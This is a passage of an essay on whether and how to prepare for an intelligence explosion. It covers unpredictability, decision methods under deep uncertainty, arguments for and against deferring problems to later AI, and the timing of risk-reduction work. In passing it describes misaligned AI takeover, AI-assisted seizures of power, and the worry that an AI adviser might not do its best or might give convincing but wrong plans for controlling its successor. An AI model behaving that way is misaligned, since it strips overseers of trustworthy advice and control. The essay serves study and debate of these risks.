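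### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper made a harder version of the argument, which doesn't mention superhuman minds, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, that no scientific method can predict this growth, and that nobody can therefore predict the course of history. He was arguing against Marxism and similar theories, which claimed to have found the laws of historical development. His argument seems to apply even better to an intelligence explosion, which consists almost entirely of growing knowledge.

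The second premise is plausible because predicting a discovery in full requires already having made it. Anyone who could have described the transistor and how it works in 1920 would have invented it. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on Popper's argument, notes that he did not regard this brief reasoning as a logical proof. He claimed to have proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

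Even if the proof is sound, it concerns the content of discoveries, and forecasters can sometimes predict the pace of discovery without knowing the content. Chip makers planned for decades around a steady rise in the number of transistors on a chip without knowing in advance which inventions would produce it. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the returns to research effort apply the same approach to software, since they don't depend on identifying any future improvement. Popper would have answered, rightly, that a trend is not a law and may stop at any time, but even such a trend is much better for a planner than nothing.

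Popper himself said his argument ruled out predicting historical developments only in so far as new knowledge might influence them, which left other social predictions possible. He also distinguished two useful kinds of prediction: that a typhoon is coming, and that a shelter must be built in a certain way to withstand one. He called the second kind technological, and he thought social planning should rely on it, in small steps that people can correct. One such prediction is that if two states share information about accidents, each is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. We can make this prediction without claiming that an accident will happen, or when.

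A singularity makes even this harder, because shelter builders have to know how hard the wind can blow. The prediction about two states assumes that human officials still decide what counts as an attack, so it may fail if machines take over that decision. Popper's reply therefore supports measures that work before the event or early in it more than those that have to work long afterwards.

### When we cannot tell good effects from bad

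Some philosophers doubt that we can foresee the effects of anything we do, with or without a singularity. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagined a bandit in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC, who spares a pregnant woman. She turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. The bandit could not have known this, and Lenman argues that we are no better placed. Any act that changes who is born has effects that spread for as long as there are people, and we can foresee only a tiny part of them. If the right act is the one with the best total consequences, we have almost no idea which acts are right.

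Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) argues that unforeseeable effects don't always prevent a reasoned choice. If you help someone across a road, you delay a few drivers by seconds and may change which children are conceived that night. One of those children might become a tyrant, but the same is true if you don't help. You have no reason to think a tyrant is more likely either way, so these possibilities cancel out and you can decide by the effects you can foresee. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

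She also describes complex cluelessness, in which there are real reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that prevents deaths from malaria. Preventing these deaths may raise or lower the future population, and either change could be good or bad. There are serious arguments for each possibility. Many measures against a dangerous singularity look like this. If careful developers pause for a year, they gain time to test their systems, but careless rivals may catch up. Research that makes AI more reliable also makes it more profitable, which could speed up the race. These arguments don't cancel out as the drivers' delays do.

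Apart from I. J. Good's docile machine, the best reply is that a plan need not aim at the best total consequences for all time. That requirement comes from consequentialism, and Lenman took cluelessness to be an objection to that theory. Bratman's test is whether the means could serve the planner's own end. If a health ministry wants hospitals to keep working through a wave of AI-designed disease, it can judge whether spare ventilators would help without knowing how the survivors' descendants will behave in the year 4000. The reply fails for anyone whose end is the welfare of everyone who will ever live, and many people who urge preparation have that end.

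Bostrom's tracks might help planners deal with Lenman's ripples, the large and unforeseeable effects that small causes go on having. If the world settles into one of a few lasting states soon after the singularity, most of the ripples die out, and planners only have to consider how an action changes the chance of each state. That would be easier to think about than an endless chain of births. But they would still have to judge whether a pause makes a good state more likely, and the arguments on both sides apply to that question too.

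### Outcomes nobody has listed

Everything so far assumes that planners can name the possibilities. The owner of the house by the river knows that the water may rise by half a metre or by three. But she has never considered a landslide from the hill behind the house, so she has no estimate of its probability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, lists among its challenges destructive technologies "we haven't yet concretely anticipated". Nobody can plan separately for each technology in that category.

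In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson describe two ways a person's awareness can grow. She may split a possibility she already had into finer ones, as when she learns that a flood can come from the river or from the drains. Or she may add a possibility that was not on her list, such as a landslide. The second kind is more troublesome because the probabilities she gave to the old list were supposed to add up to 100 percent, and there is no obvious rule for adjusting them to include the new possibility.

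One way to prepare for what can't be foreseen is to learn to recognise the situations in which surprises are likely. A builder who renovates old houses adds a reserve to every estimate because he has opened enough walls to know that he will find problems, even if he can't say which ones. A planner can likewise keep money, trained people and spare time uncommitted for a singularity. But the builder can base the size of his reserve on past jobs, while nobody can say from experience how large a reserve a singularity calls for.

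Anthony DiGiovanni is less hopeful. In a 2025 series of essays on unawareness, he argues that people who want to benefit everyone impartially, over the whole future, cannot compare their options. They are unaware of so many possible outcomes, and describe the rest so coarsely, that any precise estimate of overall value would be arbitrary. In his view, an honest estimate is a wide range, and the ranges for different actions overlap too much to show which action is better. He applies the same argument to the usual fallback of building capacity for later decisions, since we are also unaware of many ways people could use that capacity.

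His conclusion seems hard to avoid for someone who has only that aim. But it applies only to that aim and doesn't show that all actions are equally good. It counts equally against doing nothing, whose consequences over the whole future are just as obscure. Keeping a city's water supply running for the next ten years is a small enough aim that engineers can list most of the ways the supply could fail, and a reserve can cover some of the others.

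### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Planners in water management and climate policy face milder versions of these problems and have developed methods for them. The standard term is deep uncertainty, which means that people cannot agree on the probabilities or cannot list all the outcomes. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out one influential method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a book from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Later versions of the method are called robust decision making.

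Lempert and his colleagues start with the possible actions, whereas an ordinary analysis starts with a forecast and looks for the action that is best if the forecast is right. The planners write down what they could do, what they are unsure of, what would count as success, and a model that connects the three. They then run the model on many possible futures, often thousands, and record how each action does in each future. Next, they take a promising action, find the futures in which it fails, and look for what those futures have in common. They use this to improve the action, for example by adding a sign that would make them change course, and run the model again. Finally, they ask how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be before another action became preferable. People who disagree about the probability can often agree on whether it is above or below that figure.

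The book applies the method to economic growth and pollution over the twenty-first century. Policies fixed in advance did badly in some futures. A policy that set a target and relaxed it if the costs proved too high did acceptably in most futures.

The first step Lempert et al. recommend, writing down several futures, is familiar from discussions of the singularity. Even Vinge, who proposed the prediction horizon, did this when he turned to planning. In *Singularity*, a message he sent to the open discussion, Vinge (1998) listed possibilities "for planning purposes": no singularity, a hard (fast) takeoff and a soft (gradual) takeoff. He thought a very hard takeoff was most likely, followed by no singularity.

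An invented example shows how a comparison might work. A government can do nothing, build general capacity (independent testing laboratories, secure power grids, officials who understand AI) or drastically restrict AI development. Each action has a payoff from 0 to 10 in each possible future. An action's regret is the best payoff available in that future minus the action's own payoff.

| Action | No explosion | Slow explosion | Fast explosion | Largest regret |
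|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 (regret 0) | 2 (regret 4) | 0 (regret 8) | 8 |
| Build general capacity | 9 (regret 1) | 6 (regret 0) | 4 (regret 4) | 4 |
| Drastic restriction | 3 (regret 7) | 5 (regret 1) | 8 (regret 0) | 7 |

A government that wants to minimize its largest regret builds general capacity, and it doesn't need to assign any probabilities to decide this. If we leave out the slow case and compare average payoffs instead, the government would prefer restriction only if it were more than 60 percent sure of a fast explosion.

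The result depends heavily on the 4 in the fast column, which assumes that laboratories and trained officials would be of some use even if years of progress took a few weeks. If events moved too quickly for any official to act, the payoff might be 0. The largest regret of general capacity would then be 8, and drastic restriction would win because its largest regret is 7. General capacity wins only if the payoff is above 1.

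The argument from unpredictability still has some force here, because although the method doesn't need probabilities, filling in the fast column requires a belief about what happens during the explosion. But the government only has to judge whether its officials and laboratories would help more than a very little, which requires much less than forecasting what the world will look like. It can look for evidence on this, for instance by running exercises in which events unfold over days.

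The government could also follow the method and improve the weak action. Suppose it builds general capacity and commits itself to restricting AI development if a certain sign appears. False alarms lower the payoff from 9 to 8 if there is no explosion, but a timely restriction raises the payoff in the fast case from 0 to 6. The largest regret falls from 8 to 2. If the sign appears too late for the restriction to take effect, the payoff in the fast case is 0 again and the largest regret returns to 8, so the choice depends on how early the sign appears.

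The regret rule has a flaw that matters when planners may have overlooked an option. Suppose the original table had a fourth action, an emergency shutdown of most computing, with payoffs of 0, 0 and 14 (extending the scale past 10). Its largest regret is 10, so the government won't choose it. But it raises the best payoff in the fast column to 14, which raises the largest regret of general capacity to 10 as well. The largest regret of drastic restriction is still 7, so it now wins. An option that nobody takes has reversed the order of two others, and an option that someone thinks of next year could do the same. A table of this kind is useful for finding out which judgement the decision depends on, but it would be a mistake to base the decision on the table alone.

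### Preparing without a view of the far side

Some preparations can be justified without predicting anything beyond the singularity. Delaying it brings benefits in the years before it, which are as predictable as any others. A direct line between two governments that might otherwise mistake an accident for an attack is also useful in those years. Secure power grids and stocks of medicine are useful even if there is no singularity, which is also why MacAskill and Moorhouse favour measures that help with many problems at once. However, a planner who had reason to think that delay would make what follows the singularity worse would have to weigh that too.

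People can also watch for signs of a singularity without knowing what would follow it. In 1998 Vinge proposed a way to tell in advance whether one was coming. If programmers went on designing large systems step by step, he would bet that complexity would defeat them and nothing dramatic would happen. If they turned to less predictable methods borrowed from biology, he thought a singularity was likely, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in biological terms. From 2012 onwards, neural networks, which programmers train on examples instead of writing out rule by rule, took over image recognition. Vinge called his idea errant speculation, and one good guess does not validate his theory. But he named an observable sign years in advance, even though he believed he could not foresee what would come after a singularity.

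Work on the goals of AI systems requires slightly more foresight. Its supporters have to believe that a machine's goals will last and will still shape what it does after it becomes far more capable than its makers. This is a prediction about what happens after the singularity, but a general one, like expecting Kasparov to win a chess game without knowing which moves he will make. If we can't predict even that much, the work has no purpose and most of the fear that motivates it is unfounded.

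Detailed plans, such as a constitution for a society of humans and superintelligent machines, fail because they depend on facts that nobody can know now. But a government can still decide who will have the authority to write such rules and how quickly those people must be able to act.

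## Is preparation pointless because later AI will settle everything?

Some people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, conclude that most preparation is wasted effort because they will have a far more capable helper later. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this the "all or nothing" view and argue against it in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

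On this view, everything depends on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. If a superintelligence is misaligned, it will take control, and the treaties people signed and the medicines they stored won't matter. If it is aligned, it will be able to draft treaties and design medicines better than people could. The conclusion is that people should work only on alignment now and leave every other problem for more capable AI to solve later, which is called deferral.

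The argument resembles an old excuse for ignoring air-raid sirens, that a shelter is useless if a bomb will kill you tonight and unnecessary if it won't. The excuse fails because going to the shelter affects whether a bomb kills you. Supporters of the all-or-nothing view avoid this mistake about alignment research, which they agree affects whether the superintelligence is aligned, but they also have to assume that nothing else does. A law that requires testing before release, or an agreement that gives researchers another year, could make alignment more likely without being research. If "alignment work" includes these, it already covers much of what other people call preparation.

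The possibility of a misaligned takeover reduces the value of work that matters only if there is no takeover, but only someone nearly certain of a takeover can treat that work as worthless. If the chance of a takeover is 60 percent, a planner should value the work at 40 percent of what it would otherwise be worth. An inexpensive and effective measure could easily still be worth taking. Unless a takeover is nearly certain, the argument that preparation is pointless depends on the claim that an aligned superintelligence would solve the remaining problems in time.

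### If not even alignment work can help

A fatalist goes further and says that alignment work can't change the outcome either, perhaps because alignment is impossible or because it is so easy that developers would manage it anyway.

Neither the belief that alignment is impossible nor the belief that it may be easy justifies giving up on preparation. A person who thinks alignment is impossible has a strong reason to stop anyone from building the machine. To justify giving up, they would also have to show that nobody can stop or even delay it. Vinge's argument against bans doesn't show this, because it is weaker against a delay. A person who thinks alignment may be easy would have to be sure that it isn't moderately hard, because those are the problems on which extra work makes a difference, and few people could claim to know this about a machine that nobody has built.

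Fatalism is also partly a prediction about what people will do, so it becomes more accurate as more people believe it. If every government assumes that the others will never agree to a limit, none will propose one. One question in the notes to an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking is whether resignation is itself part of the danger. It could be, but this shows only that fatalism is harmful if it is false.

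### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply to the all-or-nothing view mainly by asking when AI's help would arrive. They first consider how fast research could grow. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. The cost of running an AI model of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models has been growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would allow the number of AI systems doing research to grow 25-fold a year.

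If AI systems one day contribute as much to research as all human researchers together, and the trends continue, total research effort will be about thirteen times as large a year later. Human researchers alone, growing at 4 percent a year, would need about 65 years for the same increase. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI able to replace researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Their conclusion doesn't depend on the feedback loop in AI software. They estimate that even if the improvements slowed to half their present rate, AI research effort could overtake that of all human researchers and then grow another millionfold within ten years.

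Research effort can grow faster than progress, however, because discoveries get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development and particle physics, would speed up less than mathematics. The figure of 25 also extrapolates trends from early 2025 beyond anything yet observed. But their argument would hold even with less than a century of progress in a decade, because thirty years of change in ten would already be difficult for institutions that took decades to adjust to the last thirty.

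One thought experiment compresses everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 into the ten years after 1925. The first people walk on the moon in mid-1929. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

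People would not think, learn or negotiate any faster as technology sped up, so the result would not simply be the same history in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest imagining that technology develops at its actual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. An aligned superintelligence could give these people excellent advice, but they would still have to read it, argue about it and vote.

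### Problems that arrive before the help

AI systems will probably be able to cause some problems before they can solve them. For instance, AI might be able to flood public debate with persuasive falsehoods before it can help anyone govern that debate.

A more serious example is a group of people who use AI to seize power. An intermediate system, short of superintelligence, might be enough for a company's leaders or a head of government who already had money, staff and soldiers. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI itself, since a takeover is easier with powerful people helping. Nobody else could then use a later superintelligence to restore the balance, because the people who had seized power would control it. In this counterexample to the all-or-nothing view, the problem remains unsolved because the superintelligence is aligned, in the sense that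 it does what its operators want.

Sometimes it makes sense to postpone a problem until AI can help solve it. For example, governments could agree that nobody will send settlement probes beyond the solar system without wide approval, at least for a time. Superintelligent advisers could then help work out how to govern space settlement before it began. Even this kind of deferral takes preparation, because someone has to negotiate the agreement first.

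### Chances that expire

The best opportunity to deal with a problem may come before the problem arrives. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these could affect how many drones each country builds later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant agreement has remained nearly unchanged for almost sixty years, so a careless clause in a new one could still be in force during an intelligence explosion.

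Some measures take a long time. Countries take years to negotiate a treaty, and a superintelligence might not speed this up much if the delegates have to persuade voters at home. Politicians serve terms of several years, and companies can take months or years to replace a chief executive, so the people in charge when an intelligence explosion starts may still be there when it ends. Anyone who wants more responsible people in those positions has to act beforehand.

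The most interesting of these opportunities depends on not knowing who will reach superintelligence first. The United States and China could each promise that, if it gets there first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Suppose each has an even chance of winning and values an outcome by the square root of the share of the world's resources it would control, so the first tenth is worth much more to it than the last. Without an agreement, the winner takes everything, and the outcome is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser, or 0.5 on average. If the winner has to leave the loser 20 percent, the outcome is worth 0.89 to the winner and 0.45 to the loser, or 0.67 on average, so both countries should sign. Once one country has won, it has no reason to sign, because sharing would reduce the value of its outcome from 1 to 0.89.

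By the same arithmetic, the winner also has no reason to keep a promise it made earlier. In Bratman's terms, the agreement passes the test of timing but may fail the test of whether the planner will follow through. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard, and suggest that AI could help. So even their best example of something that can't wait relies partly on later AI.

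### Changing the help itself

Early work can also change when AI assistance arrives, what it is like and who can use it. For example, researchers could collect good data on a particular problem now, so that developers can train a system to help with it sooner. During an intelligence explosion, getting that system a few months earlier could mean having it before the problem arises.

Decision-makers also have to be able and willing to use AI's help. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that in 2025, British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best publicly available AI models. Changing purchasing rules and training staff takes time, and getting politicians to accept advice they dislike takes longer, because many already choose advisers for loyalty rather than expertise. Even if a superintelligence could work out how to prevent a war, a president might follow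 a friend's advice instead.

The advice a superintelligence gives will depend on decisions that developers are already making. They write documents, often called model specifications, that describe how their AI systems should behave. A system might flatter its users or question their assumptions, and it might help a politician gain power or refuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI instructed to obey both the American constitution and the president. Its developers need to decide in advance what it should do if the president orders something that may be unconstitutional, and how likely a violation must be before it refuses. They can't leave this decision to the superintelligence, because the answer is part of its design.

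### What to leave and what to begin

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that many problems can be left to later AI. If AI will soon transform the search for new drugs, a laboratory that screens candidate drugs by hand today will help patients only until then. They think work on nanotechnology and on technology that reshapes people's preferences can also wait, because they expect both to come late. They would still like a few people to know these subjects well, in case those subjects affect something that comes sooner.

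"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" recommends starting now on measures whose value depends on being early. AI researchers could form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines, but they will lose most of their bargaining power when AI can do their jobs. Governments and companies could agree on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI automating half the labour of machine-learning researchers. Otherwise each advance may look too small to justify a response. Lawyers could draft rules for claims on resources in space that take effect only if the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. Philosophers could study what rights, if any, digital minds should have, a question almost nobody has worked on.

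Their proposals for wide access to AI and a large lead for one side are hard to combine. They want chip production and data centres spread across democratic countries, with many parties able to use the best AI. They also suggest that a leading power such as the United States, with its allies, could build a lead large enough to let it slow down at the critical time. They recognise a similar conflict in merging all AGI development into one project, which might reduce racing but would concentrate power.

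Their strangest suggestion is to start the intelligence explosion earlier. If developers found more software improvements now, fewer would be left for AI systems to find later, and the fastest period of change would be less extreme. This might work if we knew how close the threshold was. But Cunningham and colleagues estimate so little margin that trying this might set off the explosion it was meant to soften.

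### The case for handing over

Deferral has serious defenders, including some who work on AI safety. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* treats it as one of the main strategies for handling AI risk. The strategy is to let AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing other dangers and making strategic decisions. The reasoning is that as AI systems improve, companies that insist on human decisions will fall behind those that don't, and people will eventually be unable to control the systems anyway.

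Redwood Research's approach is more careful than the all-or-nothing view, which waits for a superintelligence. Redwood thinks it safest to hand over to systems only slightly more capable than the task requires. It also treats the handover as needing preparation. The AI systems must do their best on open-ended tasks whose results are extremely hard to check, and people have to find out whether they are doing so. An adviser that produces a convincing but wrong plan for controlling its successor would be worse than no adviser. Deferral of this kind means preparing for one event, the handover, instead of preparing separately for everything that follows.

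Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the strongest argument he saw for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was the need for defence against other AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). He expects powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection, but he added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". His argument is plausible for attacks that are too fast for human defenders. But the defences have to be in place before equally capable attackers exist, and training smarter models quickly may bring both closer. Someone also has to do the slow, ordinary preparation of installing the defences in power stations and hospitals.

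A different defence, from *We won't solve non-alignment problems by doing research*, is that most people don't care about the welfare of AI systems or wild animals, so a pause in AI development might not lead them to solve such problems. An aligned superintelligence might do better, even if nobody had designed it for the purpose. One possible compromise is to build AI of roughly human ability first, use it to work on these problems, and hold back from superintelligence until the philosophical questions are clearer. The essay's later edition from March 2026, *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, also argues that researchers who follow MacAskill and Moorhouse's approach need to explain why direct research is the right response if AI is coming soon or the problems are intractable.

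Showing that a problem can't wait for superintelligence doesn't show that anyone can solve it in the next five years. This objection weakens the case for a research programme on the rights of digital minds much more than the case for a rule that lets civil servants use better software.

*Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* argues against deferring to a superintelligence. An aligned superintelligence either has fixed values or does what its masters tell it. If its values are fixed, people must have made the important moral choices before they built it. If it obeys its masters, the outcome depends on what they want. A third option may be for developers to fix a procedure for thinking about values and leave the answers open, much as a constitution fixes how laws are made and leaves most laws to later parliaments. But they would have to choose the procedure beforehand, and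 a bad one could be as hard to undo as bad values.

### When waiting finishes the job sooner

Everyone in this dispute agrees that better tools sometimes make it sensible to wait. When computers were improving quickly, researchers with large computations had to choose whether to start immediately or wait for faster machines. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues calculated when a researcher would finish sooner by waiting. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubled every 18 months, and that the researcher could buy only one computer, at the start of the calculation.

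Let T be the number of months a job would take with today's tools, d the number of months in which the tools double in speed, and s the number of months the researcher waits. The total time until the job is finished is

s + T·2^(−s/d).

If computing speed doubles every d months, waiting to start a calculation lets a researcher finish sooner only if the calculation would take more than d/ln 2 months when started now, or about 1.44 times the doubling time. With an 18-month doubling time, this threshold is 26 months. For a longer calculation that would take T months if started now, the best wait is (d/ln 2)·ln(T·ln 2/d) months, after which the work always takes d/ln 2 months. For example, a calculation of 41.2 months is best started after a year. It then takes 26 months, so the researcher finishes about three months earlier than by starting at once.

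Suppose a government office has a two-year job and AI tools double its working speed every six months, so that T = 24 and d = 6. The break-even length is 8.7 months. The office should wait about 9 months before starting, and it will finish about 17.5 months from now. This argument for deferral depends on three assumptions that may not hold.

The most obvious assumption is that the tools can speed up the whole job. Let f be the share they can't speed up, such as public consultation or waiting for a parliament to vote. The total time becomes s + f·T + (1−f)·T·2^(−s/d). Waiting now saves time only if the part the tools can speed up, (1−f)·T, is longer than 8.7 months, so f must be below about 0.64. Even then, the office would finish sooner by doing the slow part first, if it can. Suppose half of the job is slow. If the office waits before starting anything, it finishes after about 23.5 months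 at best. If it starts the slow half immediately, it finishes that half after 12 months. The tools are then four times as fast, so the other half takes 3 months instead of 12, for a total of 15. This favours starting consultations and treaty talks now and leaving the technical drafting for later, provided that the talks don't need the draft.

The model also fixes the speed of the tools when work starts. That was reasonable for someone who could afford only one computer, but an office that subscribes to an AI service gets the improvements as they come. The difference is large for the same two-year job:

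| Choice | Finished after | Months of work |
|---|---|---|
| Start now, keep the same tools | 24 months | 24 |
| Wait 9 months, then keep the same tools | 17.5 months | 8.5 |
| Start now, upgrade continuously | 11.5 months | 11.5 |
| Wait 9 months, then upgrade continuously | 14.9 months | 5.9 |

With continuous upgrades, waiting never helps a team finish sooner. It only saves effort, about half in this case. A team with plenty of time and too much to do should therefore wait, while a team that may face a sudden deadline should start now.

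Finally, waiting helps only if the improvement happens. *Simulations* (2012), a paper on the pitfalls of computer simulation that repeats the calculation, warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. If the office waits 9 months and its tools don't improve, it finishes after 33 months instead of 24. Under the original assumption of fixed tools, waiting shortens the average time only if the expected improvement is more than about 58 percent likely. The average may also be the wrong measure if finishing after 24 months is just in time and 33 is too late.

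### Spreading effort over decades

The waiting calculation assumes that kinds of work differ only in how much the tools speed them up. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked which kinds of work should be done early and which late. He expected people to work for decades on existential risks, which are threats of human extinction or of some comparably permanent catastrophe.

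Ord's main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the less clearly we can see what it will be and what would help. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may learn that developers have switched to another kind, or that the developers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. This argument for delay assumes only that people will know more when the danger is closer, not that a superintelligent AI will help them.

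Other work gains from being early. A movement that finds out early that it is training the wrong kind of specialist can avoid training a thousand of them. A researcher who learns a skill early can use it for longer, and an organisation that becomes more efficient benefits every year afterwards. Early effort can also produce more effort. Ord estimated that an hour spent recruiting people could lead to a hundred hours of later work, though he warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse. Some research also needs an early start because it has to go through many stages in order. Ord was least certain how much weight to give this reason, because the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most.

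He concluded that people should first find the right direction, build skills and recruit others, and leave most of the specific research for later. This advice depended on when human-level AI was expected. He cited a survey in which the median expert gave a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the leading researchers gave 2050, which seemed to leave 25 to 35 years.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that uncertainty about when AI will arrive favours early work. If it comes soon, only people already working on its safety can help, whereas if it comes late, many others will have had time to contribute. He assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the effort, so going from 10 to 20 researchers helps as much as going from 100 to 200. One extra researcher is then worth ten times as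 much on a problem that will receive a tenth as much effort in total.

He compared preparing for human-level AI that comes within 20 years with preparing for human-level AI that comes 20 to 70 years from now. The relative value of work for the early case is the product of three ratios: how likely the early case is compared with the late one, how well aimed today's work is for the early case compared with the late one, and how many times more total effort the late case will receive. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked, gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The product is 3.3, so work for the early case was about three times as valuable, even though that case was much less likely.

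Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption about other people's work. In the first model, extra work today attracts no further work. In the second, it raises all later work in proportion, which helps the late case because the growth has longer to continue. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has received so far. The median estimate was that the late case had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, and makes work for the late case about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and suggested a portfolio with separate efforts for each case.

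The estimates vary too widely to support much more than that. Those for the first ratio alone ran from 0.17 to 1.7, and combining the lowest and highest estimates for all three ratios gives a range from 0.12 to about 150. The calculation's structure is more useful than its result, because it shows that an early date can deserve more attention than its probability suggests. It also explains why the all-or-nothing view is risky advice to give everyone. If everybody defers the same problem, it receives almost no effort, and the first person to work on it could achieve a great deal.

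In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, Ord gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, with an 80 percent chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years after he wrote. He defines it loosely as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of technological progress. He thinks governments and universities should do more now to guard against an early arrival, because by the time the date is clear, only the bluntest responses will be left. He also thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more.

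One of Toby Ord's examples is a book, which he says takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. His own experience offers some support, though one book is weak evidence about the next. He had worried that AI might arrive before he could finish *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, but he finished it in time, and people who now work on the largest risks have told him that it inspired them.

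In an interview with Robert Wiblin in August 2026, Ord agreed that work aimed at an early arrival has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected, but he still favoured a balanced portfolio. In March, he had guessed that if someone's best project would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be their best choice about half the time after they had allowed for AI. In the other half, he thought they should switch to something quicker.

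## When is it worth preparing for something that may never come?

A book about AI risk loses its value if transformative AI arrives before anyone has read it. Many other preparations take money or effort now and are useless if transformative AI never arrives. The usual way to decide whether to make them is to multiply their benefit if it does arrive by the probability that it will, then compare the result with the money and effort required.

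### Lead time against warning time

Suppose an event that would do 100 units of damage has a 30 percent chance of happening in 10 to 20 years, and otherwise never happens. A measure that costs 1 unit and takes five years to complete would avert 10 units of that damage. Its expected benefit is 30 percent of 10, or 3 units, so starting now has an expected net benefit of 2. The measure will probably turn out to be unnecessary, but it is worth taking if the chance of the event is above 10 percent. Two people who put that chance at 15 and 60 percent can therefore agree to take it.

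This calculation counts only the 10 units of damage that the measure averts, not the total of 100. A catastrophe ten times as large would not strengthen the case if the measure still averted only 10.

The result also depends on three conditions. The planner must have enough evidence to say whether the probability is above or below 10 percent. The measure must do no harm if the event never comes. And there must be no better use for the money, such as a vaccination programme that nets 5 for the same price.

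Even if all of this holds, it may be better to wait. If a reliable warning comes six years ahead, the planner can wait for it and spend the 1 unit only if the event is coming, which nets 30 percent of 9, or 2.7. If the warning comes only two years ahead, she can't finish the measure in time, so she saves her money and nets nothing. The case for starting now therefore depends on the lead time being longer than the warning time.

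Real warnings are less reliable than this. Waiting is better than starting now if the chance of a warning at least five years ahead is above about 74 percent. False alarms raise this threshold. Suppose that if the event is never going to come, there is still an even chance of one false alarm, which would lead the planner to waste the 1 unit. The chance of a timely warning would then have to be above 87 percent for waiting to be better.

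The planner may also be able to shorten the lead time. Suppose the first three years of work cost only 0.2, because they consist of design, training and legal drafting, and the last two years cost 0.8. She can do the first three years of work now and leave the rest until there is a warning.

| Choice | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Start now | 2.0 |
| Wait for a warning six years ahead | 2.7 |
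| Wait for a warning two years ahead | 0 |
| Do the first three years' work now and the rest after a warning two years ahead | 2.56 |

The last choice is nearly as good as having a six-year warning, as long as the early work doesn't go out of date.

In this example, "now" means "within five years", because the event can't come before year 10. Someone preparing for transformative AI has much less time to spare, since Ord's 80 percent range begins three years after he wrote.

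### Mosca's inequality

Governments already use this reasoning to prepare for large quantum computers, which nobody has built yet. Such computers could break public-key cryptography, the family of methods that lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, warned that replacing these methods would be neither easy nor fast, and that systems holding long-term secrets should switch even sooner than others. Cryptographers use a simple test known by his name. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until a quantum computer can break it. If

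x + y > z,

the organisation will not be safe in time.

For example, suppose a hospital has to keep records secret for 10 years, needs 8 years to replace its encryption, and expects the quantum computer in 15. The last records it sends under the old system, in year 8, have to stay secret until year 18, but anyone who copied them can read them from year 15. To prevent this, the hospital would have to finish replacing its encryption in 5 years. If its records had to stay secret for 20 years, even replacing the encryption immediately would not protect the ones it has already sent.

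Here y is the lead time from the earlier example. The inequality adds x because an adversary can store encrypted messages today and read them later, so part of the damage happens before the event. Waiting would therefore be safe only if a warning came x + y years ahead, which is 18 years in the hospital's case.

The official timetables don't depend on a precise date for the quantum computer. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order signed in June, gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, and until the end of 2031 to change their digital signatures. National security systems have a separate schedule. The earlier government-wide target was 2035, according to The Hacker News (2026), and the guidance for less critical civilian systems still runs to that year, according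 to *The Complete US Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Regulatory Framework in 2026*. The extra year for signatures fits the inequality, because a forger usually gains nothing from storing today's signatures, which makes x close to zero.

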